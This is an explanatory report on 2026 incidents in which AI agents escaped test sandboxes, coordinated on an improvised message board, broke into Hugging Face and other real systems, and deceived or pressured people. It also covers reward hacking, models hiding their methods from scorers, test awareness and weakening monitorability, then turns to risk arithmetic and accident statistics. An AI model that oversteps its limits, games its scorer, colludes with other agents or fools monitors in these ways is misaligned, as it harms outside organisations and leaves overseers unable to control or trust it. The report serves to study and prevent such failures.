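OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model must build a working attack on software with a known flaw. The agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a secret piece of text called the flag. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company switched off the classifiers that block dangerous requests in its products, because they would have hidden what the models could do. It relied on isolation instead, running each agent in a sandbox, a computing environment without direct internet access. Agents could still install software from an internal store called Artifactory, which many of them shared.

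The first clear signs of trouble came in May, on tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. An agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using Google Drive links that it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed. Four days later, another agent needed a missing protein database file. It reasoned that agents elsewhere might have the file, and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning Artifactory into a message board. By May 26, agents had used information from the board to reach the internet. Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI noticed the board and some of the forbidden internet access.

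In late June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the Artifactory store. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27. The staff who responded traced it to the test and saw that agents were using the store as a message board, but advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents overloaded the store, and it failed late on July 4. OpenAI then discovered the takeover, rebuilt the system and blocked the route the agents had used.

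According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. The June responders had found the agents' message board, but the leaders of incident response did not yet know about it or see why messages between agents mattered. Testing resumed on July 7, and a day later agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board by a different method. The repairs had closed particular holes in Artifactory, but the agents still had the same impossible tasks and still tended to look for a way out.

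### The attack on Hugging Face

The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour comes from Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who investigated the incident with two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 used the new board, and by July 13 they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

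An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 started the board to ask for help with a task it had concluded was impossible. The next morning it passed its notes to a second agent, which had the same task and a much larger budget. While it was active, this second agent sent roughly a tenth of all the work assignments on the board. Agents developed rules for pausing or vetoing risky steps, though one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object before it went ahead. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own scores so that others could learn from the results.

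On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private information. By the afternoon, another agent could run its own commands on one of those servers, and hundreds of agents had stopped other work to join in. OpenAI calculates that the agents went from controlling one server process to having administrator-level access to several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

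About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that were on the board when the attack sped up, more than 90% joined. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most about 6% of the agents launched ever used the board. So most agents apparently never came across the chance to join, but few of those that did turned it down.

The attack slowed early on July 12, when many agents, including its main coordinators, stopped running at about the same time. Greenblatt and the METR researchers could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13, before OpenAI knew about the attack.

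### Damage and discovery

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials for many of its internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They read private datasets and copied some of the contents into public ones. They altered one private repository, but nobody merged the change into Hugging Face's products. They also broke into a system run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base for the attack.

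Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The company was still checking whether the intrusion had affected partners' or customers' data. It had rebuilt the compromised servers, replaced credentials and brought in outside forensic specialists. The intrusion caused actual harm by any reasonable definition, although the harm could have been far worse if the agents had tried to damage the service or sell the data.

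Hugging Face detected the attack through its monitoring, which uses AI to pick out suspicious signals. It then had AI agents reconstruct events from more than 17,000 log entries. Commercial models had refused this work because the logs were full of real attack commands, so the company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous system had carried out the attack, but not whose system it was. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had taken any of OpenAI's data.

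OpenAI made the connection only after agents had attacked its own systems again. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used them to regain administrator access. They then reached the service that stores OpenAI's own passwords and keys. An alert that day led investigators to files that included Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed on July 20 that it had already replaced two of them.

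OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face breach on July 21. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quoted the company blaming GPT-5.6 Sol and an "even more capable" model. The later technical report describes the second model as a research prototype of about the same scale as Sol.

Some commentators suspected that incidents of this kind were publicity stunts to show off the developers' new tools, according to Out-Law. That is hard to believe in this case, because Hugging Face published its account and went to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible.

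### Why did the agents do it?

OpenAI gives several causes, starting with the tasks. In many attempts, no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Task for task, an unsolved one was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

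Some of the 198 unsolved tasks may just be very difficult. In others, the required flaw may not allow a successful attack. Greenblatt notes that ExploitGym's developers estimate this is true of roughly 30% to 40% of all targets. That is more than the 22% that nobody has solved, so either the estimate is too high or models have scored on some tasks by routes the developers did not intend.

An impossible task doesn't explain why an agent would break into another company, since it could also stop and report that the task is broken. OpenAI looks for the explanation in how it trained the models. In reinforcement learning, software scores each attempt at a task, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose that the intended method succeeds with probability *p* and a workaround with probability *q*, and that success earns a score of 1 however the agent achieves it.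 The average rewards are then

intended method: *p*  workaround: *q*

On an impossible task, *p* is zero. Training can then reward only a workaround, even one that succeeds just once in a thousand attempts, because an honest report of failure gets no reward.

OpenAI found examples of agents probing off-limits infrastructure during the training of the models involved. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way into the part of the system that held the original, copied it exactly and received a reward. Another had to make a social media post display a particular time, but the site offered no way to set one. The agent took administrator control of its machine and used it to change the time. In one training run that contributed to the research model, such probing became more common as training went on.

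These are cases of reward hacking, and they are the best-documented link so far between that behaviour and harm to an outside organisation, though the link is still partly inferred. OpenAI showed that training rewarded workarounds, that the workarounds became more frequent, and that the resulting model later attacked Hugging Face. A stricter test would train a second copy of the model without the broken tasks and compare the two, but OpenAI describes no such experiment.

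The research model's persistence made the problem worse. It rarely gave up on a task, and agents that worked for longer were more likely to end up on the message board. OpenAI doesn't want to remove this trait entirely, because long and difficult projects depend on it.

The messages themselves also influenced the agents. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and some had learned to cooperate through improvised channels as well. The research model had trained while the earlier board was in use, so it may have had practice at this. Greenblatt and the METR researchers add that agents may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. In that respect, the board resembled an indirect prompt injection, except that no attacker had written the messages. But the agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task.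 They joined anyway because they expected the results to be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help their peers.

OpenAI and the investigators disagree about the purpose of the attack. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Greenblatt and the METR researchers think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, since many had already concluded that no legitimate solution existed. Many agents also tried to hide from the scorer how they had obtained their answers, and these attempts left small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts.

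The agents broke into Hugging Face because they had misjudged the scorer. They had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would check whether they had used the intended method, but OpenAI's version made no such check. By the investigators' account, the agents could have earned full marks with answers they had worked out before the attack began. If this account is right, keeping the solutions off the internet would not have prevented the attack.

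### What could the investigators check?

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They could read only a small part themselves, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. The investigators saw no sign that Sol was lying to them, but they were not confident they would have caught it.

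Other limits came from OpenAI. The agreed scope ran from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the first message board in May and the July 19 break-in at OpenAI. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how good the safeguards were and how well the company had responded. The investigators could not run the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they say the report notes any important removals. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

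These limits affect some claims more than others. Hugging Face and OpenAI each had their own records of the attack, and their accounts broadly agree on what happened. The investigators' account is less independent because it relies on messages and transcripts that OpenAI supplied. The explanation based on training comes from OpenAI alone.

### A revised threat model

OpenAI advises other organisations to drop three assumptions about attacks: that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction, that it proceeds one step at a time, and that human limits on attention and coordination will slow it down. A group of agents can try many routes at once, share whatever works, and combine weaknesses that look minor on their own. OpenAI expects criminals to use such groups soon, and to use them better than its own agents did.

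It therefore recommends several safeguards that do not depend on one another. ExploitGym's isolation had relied heavily on a single shared service, Artifactory. Agents escaped through it in May, took it over in June and escaped through it again in July.

The incident also shows that threat models should include a developer's own tests as a source of harm. Security teams ordinarily watch for outsiders trying to get in. Here, OpenAI's own test supplied the skills, the computing power and a reason to attack, and the victim was an outside organisation that had no way of knowing the test was under way.

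OpenAI has since stopped using the research model, tightened the isolation of its test systems and extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and tests. Staff now receive serious alerts around the clock and are expected to pause the work if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. The company says the extended monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about their plans. But staff had received an alert in June and let the test continue, so better monitoring would not have been enough without a rule about when to stop.

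### The UK institute's test

A week after OpenAI's announcement, AISI discovered an attack by agents in one of its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to find protected data in simulated computer networks. Like OpenAI, AISI had turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, but unlike OpenAI, it had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools.

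In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The other five models took no such action in their 44 runs. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort, so 21% is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would start such an effort by itself.

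In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent files and messages to real people to get them or their AI coding tools to run its code, and planted prompt injections for other AI systems to find.

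The maintainer refused the code, though a busier one might have accepted it. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

AISI's security team noticed the activity on July 28, three days after it began, because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to track what the agents did during a run.

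As at OpenAI, the task seems to have contributed to the misbehaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the exercise. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. According to AISI's fuller technical report, quoted by Out-Law, the agents had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet". Willison wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies", which puts the responsibility on the testers. The testers did create the opportunity, but most people would know without a written rule that a training exercise doesn't permit them to deceive strangers.

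### Did the agents know that their targets were real?

At first, AISI could not tell how far the agent had believed that it was in a fictional exercise. If it had, correcting the belief might have been enough to stop it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that when AISI replayed the scenario, telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when AISI separately asked the model about attacking, it often said that doing so would be harmful. Anthropic's review, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

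The replays are evidence against the idea that the model didn't know better. They are not conclusive, because nobody in a replay is at risk, and a model that recognises the set-up may disregard what the tester says about the target.

Anthropic (2026) obtained similar results when it studied other incidents in which Claude models had attacked real systems during tests built by an outside partner. It found four such incidents, the fourth while gathering transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. In each test, the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open.

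In the worst of the four incidents, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library that most Python programmers install software from. Fifteen systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted that the model believed this, but changed its mind after rerunning it from various points in the transcript. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when they saw the same outputs without the history of the task. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

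Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but wrongly assumed that the exercise included it because the company shared a name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 became much less likely to proceed. Clearer instructions might therefore have prevented its attack, but they would probably have done less to stop Mythos 5.

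In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often and more often wrote that they were being tested. Anthropic found a similar pattern in a simulated version of the Python incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, versus about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after writing that the environment was simulated.

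Their remarks about testing make the improvement hard to interpret. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test might behave worse in real use, while one that attacks only because it thinks nothing is real might behave better. But the second model would have to recognise when it is in real use, which Mythos 5 could not or did not do.

### Do tests without safeguards say anything about ordinary use?

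The tests differed in how agents reached the internet and whether they cooperated, but all of them ran without the developers' usual cyber safeguards.

| Test | Internet access | Cooperation between agents | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | Blocked, but agents found a way out | About 1,200 agents on a shared board | Break-in at Hugging Face, with theft of code and credentials |
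| Anthropic's Mythos 5 run | Left open by mistake | None | Malicious package on 15 systems, entry to a company's database |
| AISI's runs | Open on purpose | Later agents reused an earlier agent's accounts | None found |

All three organisations note that the public does not get models in this form. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. Adding the system prompt and surrounding software of its commercial products could cut the rate more than 100-fold. OpenAI also found that a second model, which reviews risky actions in its coding product, would have flagged most of the dangerous steps in the runs OpenAI tried it on.

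The 100-fold figure is preliminary, and OpenAI has not published the baseline rate. If 5% of agents without the production set-up attacked outside systems, a 100-fold reduction would leave 0.05%, or 10 agents in a run of 20,000. That would be a great improvement, but at Hugging Face one agent's discovery was enough to get hundreds of others working.

Anthropic likewise found that the classifiers in its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and that those in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two of them. A new monitor that reads models' reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to the same conclusion. OpenAI's confidence in this kind of monitoring may therefore depend on its agents continuing to describe their actions accurately.

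These results are good reasons not to apply the tests' attack rates to ordinary customers. Anthropic also considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked the model to carry out a cyberattack, and AISI knows of no clear sign of it outside testing. But safeguards are sometimes missing outside laboratories too. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited organisations for defensive security work without the classifiers built into Fable 5. OpenAI's research agents also routinely ran without production safeguards, so the ExploitGym runs count as ordinary use in a threat model of an AI company's own laboratory.

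The events of May are the best evidence that the problem extends beyond hacking tests. The agents that first tried to get round OpenAI's network controls were filling in a spreadsheet and looking for a protein file. They were still in training, and they did little harm. But missing files and dead links are common in office work, and an agent that treats them as obstacles to get past may cause trouble in a company that never asked it to hack anything. OpenAI could measure how much of this tendency remains in its products by giving them ordinary tasks with a necessary file missing. It could then count how many agents ask the user for the file and how many search for it in places they don't have permission to look.

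## Do these failures fade as models improve?

Testers repeat some measurements across model generations, and several show improvement. For example, newer Claude models break out of a weak sandbox far less often, and OpenAI's newer models invent fewer facts. But these tests measure how often a model fails when it has the opportunity. The damage agents do also depends on how many opportunities each task contains, how many tasks people give them, and how much harm each failure does.

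A better model is usually less likely to make a harmful error at any single step. But the chance of at least one such error during a task, and the total losses from all tasks, can still rise if people respond by giving the model longer tasks, more tasks or wider access.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

The chatbots that invented medical qualifications for Aesthetify's doctors and a login policy for Cursor should have replied that they did not have the answer. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, built AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, to test for this fault. It argued that tests which reward right answers without penalising wrong ones encourage developers to train models that attempt every question. In November 2025, all but three of the models it tested were more likely to invent an answer to a difficult question than to give the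 correct one.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% and its Gemini 4 Carbon 11%. Artificial Analysis reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). All four are leading models, so the rate clearly doesn't just fall as capability rises. A low rate also doesn't require a capable model, since one that declined every question would score 0%. In September, the lowest rate was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

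Developers have nevertheless greatly reduced guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the guessing rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while the share of correct answers rose by four points. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports a rate of 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The later rise to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra may not be a real reversal, because Artificial Analysis removed in October the questions that had become too easy.

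People who rely on a model's answers care more about how many are wrong. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which lets readers estimate this.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | about 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
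| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Of the three models, Fable 5.1 has the most knowledge and gives the most wrong answers. Carbon has less knowledge but gives less than a quarter as many wrong answers, because it declines to answer far more often. A model's tendency to decline seems largely separate from its knowledge. But a business might not want a chatbot that fails to fully answer more than a third of difficult questions, even if the alternative sometimes makes up a refund policy.

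OpenAI's own figures are much lower. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI changed to 2% later the same day. It also changed the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI described the changes as fixes to make the numbers its best estimate of performance. Its measure evidently differs from the one that produced 51%, but both show an improvement from Sol to Astra. It is therefore fairly certain that the rate fell, though the size of the drop depends on the test.

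### Fewer escapes from a weakened sandbox

Overreach fell sharply from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2. Anthropic ran its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted the scenarios in which they used credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) likewise reports that Mythos 5.2 had become better at finding software flaws while escaping less often.

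This is a nearly thirteenfold fall in well under a year, and it counts against the expectation that a trained tendency to reach the goal by any route will persist or grow. Opus 5.5 is less capable than Mythos 5.2 but has almost the same rate, which suggests that training mattered more than capability. The result is also relevant to Fable 5.2, which anyone can use and which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards against misuse (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

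Mythos 5 was also an unusually bad baseline, since it took nearly all of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests. Anthropic then had strong reason to train against this kind of behaviour in particular, and training against one known form of overreach may leave others in place. In September, the system card for Mythos 5.1 raised Anthropic's overall assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents, and the rating remained "low" for Mythos 5.2.

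The 3.1% is a rate per opportunity, since Anthropic built a way out into the test. Most ordinary work contains no such opening, so the rate per task in normal use should be much lower. The four intrusions that Anthropic found in its own transcripts show how much the rate depends on the denominator. The first three came from a search of about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which Claude might have had internet access, a rate of one in 47,000. All four divided by the 481 million transcripts in the later, wider search give a rate of about one in 120 million. The second rate is lower because most runs in the larger set gave Claude little or no chance to break into anything, not because Claude behaved differently.

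### When a model suspects a test

Fewer failures in tests are reassuring only if the model behaves the same way outside them. Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and according to Help Net Security, Anthropic accepts that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

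To see why this matters, let *s* be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, *a* its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and *b* its rate in the others. A tester who counts all the runs together measures

*m* = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

As an illustration, suppose that the 96%, which comes from a different test, also applied to Anthropic's sandbox test, where *m* was 3.1%. If suspicion made no difference, *b* would be 3.1% too. But if the model never misbehaved when suspicious, all of the misbehaviour would have come from the remaining 4% of runs, and *b* would be 0.031 ÷ 0.04, or about 78%. Both cases give the same *m*. A tester could compare the suspicious and unsuspicious runs directly, but the comparison would be weak with so few unsuspicious runs, and those runs might also differ in other ways.

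A model can raise the possibility that it is being tested and then dismiss it. A model that suspects a test nearly all the time may also be suspicious during real work, in which case its good behaviour would carry over. A model that can tell tests from real work is more worrying. Developers could check for this by measuring how often a model voices such suspicions in ordinary customer sessions. If the share was close to 96% there too, the sandbox result would be easier to trust.

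A model's written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what it suspects. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), AISI finds that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. The paper concludes that many of the properties that let monitors catch agents are weakening, some faster than expected. In AISI's tests, recent models told to escape weak simulated sandboxes more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. If monitors miss a growing share of failures, the number of recorded failures can fall even if agents behave no better.

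### How fast are tasks getting longer?

Even a real fall in the rate per action may not make a task safer if the task has more steps. METR tracks the length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long each task takes a skilled person. It fits a curve to each model's results, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the human time for a task and *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, *h*, is the length at which the model succeeds half the time.

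*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the doubling time since 2023 was about 131 days, or 4.3 months, so the pace may have quickened, although METR has since changed its tasks.

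Part of this trend could be an artefact of METR's method. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take people, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions whether every doubling of the horizon reflects an equal improvement. In results from 26 models on 228 tasks, tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that took them two. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Models passed the easier range some time ago, so this effect could have inflated earlier growth more than the current pace.

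A more serious objection here is that people may not give agents tasks this long. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared estimates of METR's horizons, extrapolated from a broader index of capability, with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's, and Naam says the gap is growing. METR would expect some gap, because *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's tasks as self-contained and well-specified, and reports that agents do worse on messier work.

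The horizon is also measured at 50% success, far below the reliability that unsupervised work needs. If *β* were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would have a 99% chance of success only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes. METR doesn't report horizons at 99%, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones. It expects them to grow at a similar pace but hasn't measured that growth. Failed tasks also usually do no harm. For example, an agent can fail METR's test by writing code that doesn't work, without deleting anything.

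### Risk over a whole task

Suppose that each step of a task has a chance *ε* of being a harmful error, that the task has *n* steps, and that errors are independent of each other. As with repeated injection attempts, the risk per task is then

R = 1 − (1 − *ε*)^*n*

An agent with a 0.1% chance of error per step has a 9.5% chance of making at least one error in a 100-step task. A newer model might halve the error rate per step, but its owner might then trust it with a 400-step task, which would raise the chance of at least one error to 18%.

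| Agent and task | Harmful errors per step | Steps | Errors corrected in time | Risk per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older agent, short task | 0.1% | 100 | None | 9.5% |
| Newer agent, same task | 0.05% | 100 | None | 4.9% |
| Newer agent, long task | 0.05% | 400 | None | 18% |
| Newer agent, long task | 0.05% | 400 | Half | 9.5% |
| Newer agent, long task | 0.05% | 400 | Nine in ten | 2.0% |

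The newer agent is safer at the same job, and in a sense it is safer at the longer one too. The older agent would have had a 33% chance of making at least one harmful error if it had done the same 400 steps as four separate tasks. However, someone might have checked the results between those tasks and stopped after the first problem. A single long run has no such checkpoints unless the owner adds them.

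When risks are small, the risk per task is roughly the number of steps times the error rate per step (*n* × *ε*), so it stays constant only if the error rate falls as fast as the number of steps rises. If owners always gave agents the longest tasks the agents could manage, and steps grew in proportion to human working time, the error rate would have to fall about tenfold a year to keep the risk per task constant. Anthropic's sandbox figures fell faster than that, but they are rates per scenario, not per step. OpenAI's guessing rate fell less than twofold from Sol to Astra.

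But the number of steps probably doesn't grow in proportion to the time horizon. METR notes that the time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra needed 24 turns per task on a benchmark of work from 44 occupations, while GPT-5.6 Sol needed 45. At a 0.1% chance of harm per turn, that difference would reduce the risk per task from 4.4% to 2.4%. However, Astra's work rated somewhat lower than Sol's in blind comparisons, so some of the turns it skipped may have been useful checks.

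The assumption of independent errors is certainly wrong. When METR ran GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks close to its horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Harmful errors probably cluster in the same way, for example around tasks where a live system looks like a test copy. Suppose one task in ten contains such a trap and carries all the risk, with an error rate ten times the average. The risk per task would then be 6.3% for the older agent on the short task and 8.7% for the newer agent on the long one. Both figures are lower than before, and the gap between them is much smaller. However, repetition makes things worse, because an agent that falls into the trap once will probably do so every time it gets that task, and so will every other copy of the same model.

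Error correction could matter more than any of this. If an agent notices and repairs a fraction *c* of its errors before they do harm, *ε* in the formula becomes *ε* × (1 − *c*). Correcting half of the errors in the 400-step task brings the risk back to 9.5%, and correcting 90% reduces it to 2%. METR describes its typical long task as repeated debugging, in which each fix reveals new problems, so a model that can finish such tasks must be fairly good at recovering from mistakes.

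Skill at debugging doesn't help with every failure, though. An agent can rewrite faulty code, but it could not have restored PocketOS's bookings after deleting them. Nor will an agent correct an action it took deliberately to get round a restriction, because nothing has gone wrong with the task. As models improve, a growing share of the remaining harmful errors may therefore be irreversible or deliberate.

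### Wider access and fewer approvals

Total harm over a period is roughly

H = T × R × L

where T is the number of tasks, R the risk per task and L the average loss when something goes wrong. An agent's permissions mainly affect L, because wider access increases the potential harm from each failure, as AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes.

There is little direct evidence on how access and approval change the harm from one model to the next, and benchmarks seldom isolate this effect. AutomationBench-AA, for example, credits a model for business tasks it completes without breaking the rules set for it. GPT-6 Astra scored 69% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60%, but a model could raise its score by finishing more work while breaking rules just as often.

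Anthropic's figures for Claude Code give some idea of the size of the effect. New users skipped approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and very experienced users did so in more than 40%. If people who approve each step catch half of the harmful ones, the share of harmful steps that nobody stops would rise from 60% among new users to 70% among experienced ones, which a modest improvement in the model could offset. If they catch 90%, the share would rise from 28% to 46%, and the model's error rate would have to fall by about 40% to compensate. Skipping approvals therefore removes the most protection when people were reviewing carefully, and little when they were approving everything out of habit.

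Access sometimes narrows. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest tests after the July attacks, restricted internet access and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its work. But a company whose agents have worked well for months has no comparable reason to reduce their access.

Such a company could easily suffer more damage with a better model. Suppose it runs 1,000 of the short tasks each month with the older agent and loses $1,000 whenever a harmful error occurs. At a 9.5% risk per task, it loses about $95,000 a month. The newer agent would reduce this to about $49,000. If the company then doubles the number of tasks, its losses return to about $98,000, although it gets twice as much done. If it also gives the agent access to data worth twice as much, its losses reach about $195,000.

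## Can small failures tell us anything about catastrophic ones?

Past losses are a guide to future ones only if the future ones are of a similar kind. No agent has caused a catastrophe, so forecasts of one have to rely on lesser evidence. Some people argue that because agents already get round minor restrictions, more capable agents will get round important ones. Others argue that an agent probably hasn't spent months secretly sabotaging its developer's work, because nobody has caught one doing it. Experts on industrial accidents have tested for decades whether small failures predict large ones, and simple statistics show how weak it can be to infer that something hasn't happened because nobody has detected it.

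### The accident triangle

Herbert Heinrich, an American pioneer of accident prevention, published the best-known version of the first argument in 1931. He estimated that of every 330 industrial accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. People usually draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Heinrich thought accidents at all three levels mostly have the same causes, so a factory could prevent the worst ones by removing the causes of the common ones. According to *Detection of Common Causes between Air Traffic Serious and Major Incidents*, safety managers in many sectors still apply his theory.

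The ratio itself has little support. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, looked for the original data and could not find them. Heinrich wrote in his first edition that all 330 accidents had the same cause. In the second he called them similar, and in the third he added that they involved the same person, without explaining either change. He counted any injury reported to an insurer or the state as "major", and most of these were not even fractures. One ratio also cannot fit every hazard. Manuele points out that it would give a worker who falls from the tenth floor a ten-in-eleven chance of escaping unhurt.

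The claim about shared causes matters more for agents. *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities* tested it with incident reports from seven multinational companies. The researchers judged that 21% of reported incidents had killed or seriously injured someone, or realistically could if repeated. They then compared the causes of 55 such cases with those of 35 others. Breakdowns in life-saving rules and programmes accounted for 42% of the 55 dangerous cases and none of the other 35. Other human factors accounted for 11% of the dangerous cases and 74% of the others.

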